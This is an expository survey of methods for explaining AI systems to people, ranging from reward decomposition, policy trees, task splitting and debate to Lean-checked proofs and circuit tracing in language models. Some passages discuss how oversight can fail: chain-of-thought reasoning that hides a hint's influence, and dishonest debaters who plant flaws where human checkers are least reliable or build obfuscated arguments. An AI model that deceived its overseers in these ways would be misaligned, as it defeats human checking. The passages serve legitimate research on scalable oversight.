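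This policy was a table with an entry for every square. Like Thompson's chess table, it contained nothing that corresponded to a theme, and no entry marked a square as a door. The doors are strategic states because every route out of a room goes through one. The explanation accurately describes where the agent goes, but it suggests a purpose that played no part in choosing the moves. If someone blocked a door, an agent following the table would keep trying to go through it, whereas an agent with the subgoal of leaving the room might try the other door.

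Larger games have too many states to analyse, so Luss and colleagues consider only those within a few moves of the current position. They used a limit of eight moves for a small version of Pacman, in which the player eats food in a maze and avoids a ghost. They trained one policy to eat the food and another to hunt the ghost, and tested whether people could tell which was which. They compared their method with VIPER, which copies a policy into a decision tree, and displayed the tree's rules as pictures of the board.

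After five apparent duplicates were removed, 32 responses remained from people with technical backgrounds. Each person answered ten questions with each kind of explanation, choosing "hunt", "eat" or "unclear". They were more accurate with strategic states than with trees (p = 0.01), and called fewer than 5 percent of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25 percent of the trees. The test measured whether people could identify the policy's overall aim, for which a few typical scenes may be enough. It did not measure whether they could predict the policy's next move or its behaviour in a new maze.

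### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition divides a decision by what the agent stands to gain. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the fact that designers often add several kinds of reward into one number. If the agent learns a separate value for each of $k$ kinds, the Q-value becomes a sum:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) + \dots + Q_k(s,a).$$

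The reasons for preferring action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ are then the differences

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2),$$

one for each kind of reward $c$. A positive difference favours $a_1$ and a negative one favours $a_2$.

Suppose a driving agent receives rewards for speeding up, for changing lanes and for being in the right-hand lane. It is in that lane behind a slow car. The numbers below are invented.

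| Reward | Overtake | Slow down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| Changing lanes | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Right-hand lane | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| **Total** | **31** | **24** | **+7** |

With ten or more kinds of reward, a full list of differences could overwhelm a reader. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. They add up the disadvantages, which total 6 here, then add advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds that total. Speed is enough on its own, with an advantage of 8. The explanation is that overtaking gains more in speed than it loses by leaving the right-hand lane, and the reward for changing lanes is left out.

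If the disadvantage of leaving the right-hand lane were 10 instead of 6, speed alone would no longer outweigh it, and the explanation would need both advantages, which total 13. To show why neither can be left out, the method then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than 8, the total without the smaller advantage. The right-hand lane, at 10, is enough. The short explanation now includes all three rewards, so it is no shorter than the full one.

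Unlike a subgoal, a kind of reward, such as reward for speed, is never completed. The bars show what the agent expects to gain, but not the steps it will take to gain it. They also require someone to divide the reward into kinds that people recognise. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead had the machine find the division in Seaquest, a submarine game. One part seemed to concern refilling oxygen and the other shooting sharks, but the researchers had to infer this by studying the parts, much as Zupan and colleagues had to interpret HINT's labels.

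### Separate values that mislead

Because the agent acts on the sum, it is tempting to assume that the separate values must be a faithful explanation. Whether they are depends on how the agent learned them. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), used reward decomposition to speed up learning. It moves each part towards

$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a'),$$

as if the agent would pursue only that kind of reward from then on.

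Juozapaitis and colleagues describe a failure of the HRA agent in a small grid world with gold, cliffs and a treasure that ends the game. When the agent stood directly below the treasure, it repeatedly walked into a wall until time ran out. The value for treasure was calculated as if the agent could still take the treasure later, and the value for gold as if it would first collect the gold. The sum of these values was higher for hitting the wall than for taking the treasure. The bars correctly showed the values behind each move, so an expert could see the fault, but they were wrong as a forecast of what the agent would collect.

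The remedy is to find the action $a^+$ with the highest total value in the next state, and to use it for every part:

$$r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+).$$

Each part then estimates what the agent will receive from the policy it actually follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks, though a simple network version came very close to the correct values in the grid world.

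With this method, the bars revealed a different problem in a simulated moon landing. Designers often add small extra rewards to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. In this case, those rewards almost entirely determined the agent's choices, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The agent landed safely, so its score alone would not have revealed the problem.

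### What people learned from the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had not studied AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each turn. One group saw only the game. A second also saw bars for six kinds of reward, a third also saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's choice before they saw it explained. At the end they described how the agent decided, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

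People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw only one kind did not do significantly better than those who saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Part of the gain from bars may come from how the descriptions were marked, because people got credit for saying that the agent maximised its score. The bars displayed that idea, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned it had seen them.

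The bars did help some people notice the agent's excessive caution, which was less obvious. It predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its values while making random exploratory moves, some of which hit allies, and the values still reflected those moves after the exploration had stopped. All eight people who pointed out this caution had seen the bars.

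Prediction accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved steadily over time. At three of the 14 decisions, the group given both explanations did worst and the group given none did best. The group given both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. Some of its members tried to consider everything on the screen, when a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer.

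Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

In an earlier trial, saliency maps had added little to a selection of important moments from an agent's play. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) kept the important moments and replaced the maps with reward bars. The researchers ran one trial with a driving game (127 people after screening) and one with Pacman (159 people). Participants saw either important or randomly sampled moments, with or without reward bars, and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritised.

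Bars improved these judgements in both games (p = 0.014 to 0.018 for driving, p < 0.001 for Pacman). Showing important moments instead of random ones helped only in Pacman, and overall, combining them with bars was no better than bars alone. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars with important moments were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who saw random moments without bars. Confidence and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, so asking people whether an explanation had helped would have missed most of its effect.

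Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well, because the bars display the priorities that people had to judge. In Pacman, the researchers also determined the right answers partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, which the bars show, so that trial partly tested whether people could read the chart. Septon and colleagues call reward decomposition faithful, but they trained their agents with HRA, which can give false forecasts.

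### Copying a policy into a tree

Another approach is to train an opaque policy, record what it does, and fit a decision tree to the record. VIPER, published in 2018, is the best-known example. Saulières lists 17 works that fit a tree to a finished policy and ten that learn a tree policy from the start. *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, by Topin, Milani and colleagues, learns a tree from the start by reformulating the task so that ordinary neural-network methods can produce a policy in that form. Because the tree is the agent's actual policy, it matches the agent's behaviour exactly.

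Researchers usually measure a copy's fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found that fidelity can be a very poor guide to how well a copy plays. In Ms. Pacman, one copy matched the original 82.9 percent of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree played better than the original despite matching it only 54.7 percent of the time.

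Both results make sense. If mismatches were independent, a copy with 82.9 percent fidelity would have only a 15 percent chance of matching ten moves in a row, and one wrong turn in a maze can be fatal. The Road Runner tree may be a good replacement for the agent, but it explains the agent poorly because the two disagree almost half the time.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) recommends comparing the extracted rules with the agent's recorded actions and also using the rules to play the game. The second test shows how much performance a user would lose by replacing the agent with the rules.

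Even a high fidelity score should be compared with a baseline. In a follow-up, *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted their copies to all the states the agent visited in 1,000 games, instead of a few dozen selected ones. One of their Ms. Pacman agents took the same action throughout the recorded play. A rule that always chose that action would have perfect fidelity on the record, but it would not show what the agent responds to.

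The trees are also hard to understand. Qian and Zhao compress each screen into 16 numbers, and one of their trees begins by testing whether the twelfth is at most 14,173.283. They concede that these numbers have no clear meaning. In their trial, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning had to work out which action the tree would choose. This tests whether people can follow the tree's steps, not whether they understand it or know how often it agrees with the agent.

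A copy that matches the agent's past actions may still have different reasons for them. A further test is to change the agent based on the explanation and see whether it improves. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) identified why a trained language model gave unsatisfactory responses and used those explanations to retrain it. The responses improved, which the paper counts as proof of high fidelity. This shows that the explanations were useful for improving the model, but retraining can help even when an explanation is wrong.

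### Rules in logic

Rules can avoid meaningless numbers if they are written in terms people choose. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use the same family of methods that produced PAL's chess tactics. They describe each state in terms such as "a wanted shelf is one square to the north" and search for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the agent's recorded actions. In one task, two agents carry shelves around a warehouse. Under one learned rule, an agent goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one square to the north.

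To see how well the rules fit, Veronese and colleagues calculate an activation rate for each action:

$$\frac{\text{times the agent took the action and the rules recommended it}}{\text{times the agent took the action}}$$

The rate for the whole set of warehouse rules rose from about 8 percent early in training to a peak of almost 30 percent, so the rules look sensible but leave most of the behaviour unexplained. The rules for picking up and putting down a shelf had the highest rates, which stayed fairly high in larger warehouses. Veronese and colleagues think turns and forward moves are harder to capture because an agent can often substitute some moves for others, such as three left turns for one right turn.

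The measure also makes the rules look better than they are, because it ignores cases where they recommend an action the agent did not take. Rules that recommended every action in every state would score 100 percent. A fairer measure would also count how often the agent took the recommended action.

Veronese and colleagues judged the rules "human-readable" by inspection and did not test them with people. The rules are easy to misread, and the researchers seem to have misread one themselves. They explain it as making an empty-handed agent load when it is one cell directly below a wanted shelf. But the conditions they print put the shelf at distance zero to the east and to the south, which suggests that the agent is already on the shelf's square.

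The rules can also go out of date while the agent is still training. In both multi-agent tasks, the extracted rules kept changing after the agents' scores had levelled off. An explanation made when the score first stopped rising could therefore describe a policy the agent no longer follows.

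## Splitting a language model's task into steps people can check

Game-playing agents are hard to explain partly because their states and subgoals are usually lists of numbers. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can write its subproblems as plain-language questions. It can also take on tasks too long for a person to judge as a whole, such as summarising a novel, so researchers have tried splitting these tasks until each piece is small enough for someone to check.

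### Factored cognition and amplification

The research organisation Ought called this approach factored cognition. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described splitting the work of answering a hard question into small pieces that need little context, so that the people supervising each piece don't have to understand the whole task. Shapiro's chess experts, by contrast, knew the whole endgame and split it themselves.

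Ought first tried the idea on people. Seven to ten participants met online for each of seven one-hour sessions. In all but one session, they worked together on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Ought called the sessions exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against the idea.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the splitting into a training method, iterated amplification. They meant it for tasks that are too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes its simplest form, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. With subquestions, one round goes like this:

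1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. The current model answers them, and the person combines the answers.
3. Researchers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person starts again on harder questions, with the improved model as helper.

If every question splits into five, the first round produces a model that answers in one step what previously took five small answers. After six rounds, a single answer replaces $5^6 = 15{,}625$ small ones, although the person never combined more than five at a time. This works only if the model imitates well, because each round builds on the previous model's answers. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simple algorithmic tasks, which are much easier to split cleanly than most questions people care about.

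### Summarising a novel in layers

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the same idea to whole novels. They worked at OpenAI with versions of its model GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. The model therefore had to summarise in layers:

1. A fixed program cuts the book into passages.
2. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages in view for context.
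3. The program joins a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarises the result.
4. The program and the model repeat step 3 until one summary covers the book.

Wu and colleagues aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten at each layer. At a factor of seven, four layers turn 300,000 words into about 125.

To train the model, people wrote sample summaries for it to imitate and then chose the better of two summaries it had written. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it, which in the upper layers was other summaries rather than the book. Otherwise they would have had to read a whole book for each judgement, which Wu and colleagues estimated would cost over 50 times as much.

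For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15 percent received a 5. These scores overlapped with those for human summaries, but the model did much worse on average.

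Some of the model's mistakes came from splitting the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A person who checked the summary against the same passage could easily have approved it. Someone with the whole tree of summaries could trace the claim back to its source, but would need a reason to doubt it first.

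The summaries also lacked coherence and often read like lists of events. One version of the model had learned only by imitation, and its best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves straight to American policy in the Middle East without explaining who she is. Each statement may accurately summarise some passage.

Other information is lost as summaries are combined into higher-level ones. A clue in a mystery may look unimportant until the last chapter, and a character's growing resentment may show only in signs too small to include in any one chapter's summary. A person checking one summary at a time would have no reason to object to either omission.

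Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single layer, as one would expect if mistakes at each layer carry over into the next. Training on every layer didn't solve this. It worked about as well as training on only the first group of passages and their joint summary, and the last model trained on all the layers was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Current models can process a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to work from fragments. The layers are now useful mainly to a person who has not read the book and still needs to work that way.

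### Answering each subquestion alone

A model that reads everything at once can also write out its reasoning (a "chain of thought") before it answers. A person can check these steps, but they may not faithfully explain the answer. Earlier studies found that models could follow a hint in the question without mentioning it, and often kept the same answer after researchers cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it.

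In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting the question would help. In one example, the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model first writes two subquestions, asking when each band formed. It then answers each in a separate session, without seeing the original question or the other subquestion, and gives 1996 and 2004. In a final session, it receives the original question with both answers and chooses "yes".

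The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in one session where it can see the original question. They ran a single model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests.

| Result | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one session | Subquestions, separate sessions |
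|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the steps | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The intermediate method shows where the improvement came from. When the researchers put a mistake into the steps, most of the gain came from the question-and-answer format, and separate sessions added only about five points. The gain in resistance to a user's wrong suggestion came entirely from separate sessions, since subquestions answered in one session did worse than a chain of thought. In a separate session, the model is asked only when Paramore formed and doesn't see what the user believes. The suggestion still has some influence because the model sees it again when it combines the answers.

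Using separate sessions lowered accuracy by about four points compared with a chain of thought. Accuracy was still higher than the 79.7 percent the model scored when it was given worked examples and answered without reasoning. Some errors came from subquestions that made no sense outside their original context, like the request for a hand in *Pride and Prejudice*. The model sometimes repeated such a subquestion instead of rewording it.

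The test with planted mistakes is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Changing 1996 to 1998 shouldn't change the answer about the two bands, and a model that notices a mistake and ignores it would look unfaithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct access to the model's real reasoning, and that other models might behave differently. Their results may not carry over to later models trained to reason at length.

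Even in the best case, the steps explain only how the model combined its answers. They don't explain where the date 1996 came from, but a person can look it up without trusting the model. Ought's *Factored Cognition* places systems on a spectrum from those where people supervise each reasoning step to those where people supervise only the final result. Splitting a question helps people supervise each step if they can settle the smallest subquestions themselves.

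### How checking errors add up

Even when every step is easy to settle, a person will sometimes misjudge one. If she judges each of $n$ independent steps correctly with probability $p$, she judges them all correctly with probability

$$p^n.$$

| Steps | 99% reliable on each | 99.9% reliable on each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

To have a 95 percent chance of judging all 100 steps correctly, she can make only about one mistake per 1,950 steps on average. Finer splitting helps if it cuts her error rate per step by a larger factor than it increases the number of steps. For example, if ten steps that she judges with 99 percent reliability become 100 steps that she judges with 99.9 percent reliability, her chance of judging them all correctly stays at about 90 percent.

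Some checking mistakes are more harmful than others. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong, a checker who is 99 percent reliable has only a 1 percent chance of missing it, but a 63 percent chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of the 99 sound steps. Most of her mistakes would therefore waste time rather than let a false conclusion through.

A second checker could greatly reduce errors. If two people check every step and correctly settle any disagreement, they accept a wrong verdict only when both make the same mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, this happens once in 10,000 steps, and their chance of judging all 100 steps correctly rises to 99 percent. But mistakes are often related. For example, two people who read the same passage of *Pride and Prejudice* out of context are likely to misunderstand it in the same way.

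The calculation also assumes that flaws occur at random. Someone who wants a false conclusion to pass would put the flaw in the kind of step that people judge least accurately, where they are less than 99 percent reliable.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A person checking all 15,625 pieces of the earlier example would very likely make a mistake, so some researchers want a second model to direct the person to the piece that matters. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest in which two models take turns making short statements, and a person judges which model gave the most true and useful information.

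In a recursive debate, debater A splits the problem into subproblems and gives an answer to each. Debater B picks one answer to dispute, and A then splits that subproblem. With five subproblems at each of six layers, B makes six choices and the person judges only the last disputed answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that checking one path may have to be enough, because a version of the reasoning that a person could judge in full may be too long even for the AI to write out.

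The method relies on B being able to find A's mistake. Barnes and Christiano ran many debates between people and described in *Debate update* how this can fail. In an obfuscated argument, A splits the problem so that one of the answers is wrong but neither debater can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example about prime numbers.

If debater A wants to pass off 91 as prime, it can claim that no number from 2 to 9 divides 91, and split this into claims about 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9. Debater B wins by disputing the claim about 6–7, since 7 × 13 = 91. But B would probably lose if the number had 600 digits and were the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters could use a fast test to find out that the number isn't prime, but the test wouldn't reveal the factors, and no published method can find them in a reasonable time. If A split the possible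 divisors into ten ranges, nine of its claims would be true, and B would have to guess which one was false.

The judge could settle this case by accepting the fast test, but B won't always have a shortcut that a person can follow. Without one, B can only tell the judge that the argument contains a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest B could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts such complaints, honest debaters lose whenever their arguments are long. If the judge rejects them, dishonest debaters can win by making their arguments long enough.

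In prover-estimator debate, B estimates the probability that each of A's answers is right and no longer has to find the flaw. A has to pick an estimate to challenge. Suppose A makes 100 claims, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. B can give each claim a probability of 99 percent, which implies that about one claim is false. That is reason enough to doubt a conclusion that needs all 100. A can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, because A doesn't know which claim is false either.

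The same doubts can defeat an honest argument. If all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, B can give each claim a 99 percent probability and make the conclusion look doubtful. The paper's guarantee therefore assumes the argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the subproblems don't change the answer to the main question. A conclusion that holds if any 60 of the 100 claims are true would be stable. If honest debaters can find stable arguments, they can win with about as much computation as their opponents use.

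This mathematical result applies to ideal debaters, and it doesn't show how many important questions have stable arguments. It also requires a judge who gets the smallest claims right. A person might find it easier to weigh 100 pieces of independent evidence than to follow a chain of 100 steps, but in many subjects the argument can only be made as a chain.

### Proofs checked to the last step

A mathematical proof is usually such a chain, because one false step can ruin it. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step by machine, as Isabelle did for king and rook against king. A checker that makes no mistakes has $p = 1$, so the length of the proof doesn't matter. In 2026 AI models used Lean to prove results that had been open for decades. These proofs are an extreme case of fine division, since a machine verified every step but almost nobody understood the whole proof at first.

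Formal proofs are much longer than the ones people write. The length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one is called the "de Bruijn factor". In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow suspects that this factor is very large in his field. A commenter puts it at around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. At that rate, a 20-page proof would take up 20,000 pages, twice as many as van Emden and Vellino's printed table for king and queen against king and rook.

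Much of this length comes from details that mathematicians would not mention. Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026). A classic proof by Clemens Lautemann depends on a clever formula and an argument about probabilities, and AI could formalise the probability argument without much trouble. The proof also requires that a computer can evaluate the formula quickly. Fortnow found this so obvious that he left it out when he explained the proof in 2025, but it is very complicated to formalise in Lean. A reader who judged the importance of each part by its length would therefore focus on the wrong part.

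People can also check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

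On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results by one of its models, some with Lean proofs. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large sets of equations of the form $x_i - x_j = b$, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. According to the conjecture, even if some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies 1 percent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

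In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, came to understand the proof. On the night of the release, she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. She wanted to know what one component was supposed to guarantee, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to piece the answer together from claims throughout the paper. The next day, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs.

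About three weeks later, after studying the proof with Astra and several colleagues, Moshkovitz gave other researchers her "mental map" of it. She describes the main innovation as a new code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, called "Hadamard with a noise test". In her talk, she explains roughly how the code fits into the proof, then how to construct it, and then why it works. Like one of Shapiro's subproblems, the code has a name and a clear purpose, so a listener can see what it is for before learning how it works. The Lean proof had already established that the result was correct, but Moshkovitz and her colleagues still had to find parts that people could use to think about it.

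A proof can be hard to follow even for someone whose work led to it. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses a proof that starts where his own paper left off. He presumes the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. OpenAI also supplied a record of the model's reasoning, which he found "interesting but opaque" because it jumps straight from the problem statement to the key idea.

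Proving a weaker result sometimes makes the proof easier to understand. The exponential time hypothesis held that any method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true, needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for formulas with $n$ variables, where $c$ is some fixed positive number. In late October, OpenAI released a refutation with a Lean proof. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), another of Fortnow's posts, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote their own proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the fastest possible method. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month after the first. Janičić and colleagues had made a similar choice with their looser rule for squeezing Black's king.

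Fortnow notes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written a version that people can follow. Some may never write one. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for the 2027 STOC conference, a leading meeting in theoretical computer science, writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee worries about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

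The committee therefore requires a video with every paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should spend 20 to 30 minutes on the key ideas, the intuition behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may prepare their slides with AI, but one of them must appear in the video and give the talk. The paper must still contain every proof. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

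This treats understanding as something to check separately from correctness, as Shapiro did. A recorded talk is a weaker test than Sipser's, though. Sipser could interrupt Fortnow and ask for the intuition, whereas an author can rehearse a video and a reviewer watching it cannot ask the author questions.

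## Taking a neural network apart into readable components

When a language model answers subquestions in separate sessions, a person can see how it used the date 1996 to compare two bands, but not how it arrived at that date. The network produced the date through a long series of multiplications and additions. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to divide those calculations into parts people can understand.

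Shapiro's experts first divided the task into subproblems, which the finished program had to use, and they redesigned any that caused trouble. Researchers who open a trained network find its calculations already in place and have to work out where one part ends and the next begins. The network may not contain the divisions a person would choose. For example, a person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would probably think of Texas first, but a model might have memorised the answer.

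Michie influenced later work mainly through Muggleton, who went on to develop inductive logic programming. That research produced PAL's chess tactics, the rules for the Island Game and the warehouse agents' rules. The methods for taking neural networks apart have other origins. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, take the word "feature" partly from the feature detectors of neuroscience, and Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the principle that the shortest description of some data is the best one. Both groups resemble Shapiro only by analogy, in that they want parts a person can read.

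### Looking for chess concepts

Chess is a convenient test because players have names for many of its ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues used probes to find many of these ideas in AlphaZero's network. Each layer of a network turns one list of activations into another. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers fit to one layer's activations to predict whether a position has some property, such as a threat of checkmate. If the formula also works on new positions, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

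In November 2025 Lomasov and colleagues reported a less encouraging result for a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 percent. If the concepts were tested as yes-or-no questions with both answers equally common, guessing would score 50 percent, so the lowest scores would mean that the probe found nothing.

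The deeper layers are closer to the choice of move. They may represent concepts that players lack, or they may encode familiar concepts in a form that a simple formula can't recover. They may also have dropped information that the network no longer needs.

Researchers using a probe have to name a concept before looking for it, a restriction that Schut and colleagues avoided when they searched AlphaZero for ideas to teach grandmasters. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. A network could record every doubled pawn without this ever affecting a move, so researchers have to follow its calculations from one step to the next to find out what information it uses.

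### Replacing neurons with features

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and neurons then process the information at each token. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and turns the total into an activation. Training sets the weights, which are most of the network's parameters.

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore train a second network that replaces the neurons with more readable units, called features. This second network is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to that layer and all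 later ones.

Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{penalty for active features}).$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the output of the original neurons in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the transcoder's approximation of it. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the approximation less accurate, so the researchers give up some accuracy for readability before they explain anything.

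Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 are active on an average token, and the error in reproducing the neurons' output is 21.7 percent. In a smaller, 18-layer model, they replaced all the neurons at once, and the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in half of their tests. The tests left out tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

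### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Haiku. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". To see whether it had worked out the state on the way, they took these steps:

1. They ran the model on the prompt and recorded which features were active.
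2. They added an error node wherever the features failed to reproduce the original activations, and kept attention exactly as it was in the original run. With these corrections, the replacement gives the same output as the model on this one prompt.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The features and contributions form a network called an attribution graph.
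4. They removed the features and connections that had little influence on the answer.
5. They grouped features with similar roles into larger nodes, called supernodes, and named them.
6. They went back to the original model and changed the activations to test the account.

The contribution in step 3 is a feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to another feature. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. The total input to "say Austin" is the sum of all such contributions.

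The resulting graph has two main paths. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and this group together activate features that promote the answer "Austin". Researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of connected features that does a job like this.

The tests supported the account. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

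The swap is good evidence that Texas is a real intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently uses this shortcut together with the inference through Texas.

Texas works much like an intermediate concept in one of Shapiro's trees, although nobody put it there. Another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples is closer to a subgoal. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model then wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for that word, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

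### Pruning, grouping and naming

The simple diagram of Dallas, Texas and Austin is partly the researchers' work. An unpruned graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measure what pruning costs with a completeness score, roughly the share of the influence on the graph's important nodes that comes from features still in it. The rest comes from error nodes and from features they have removed. They give these figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym:

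| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

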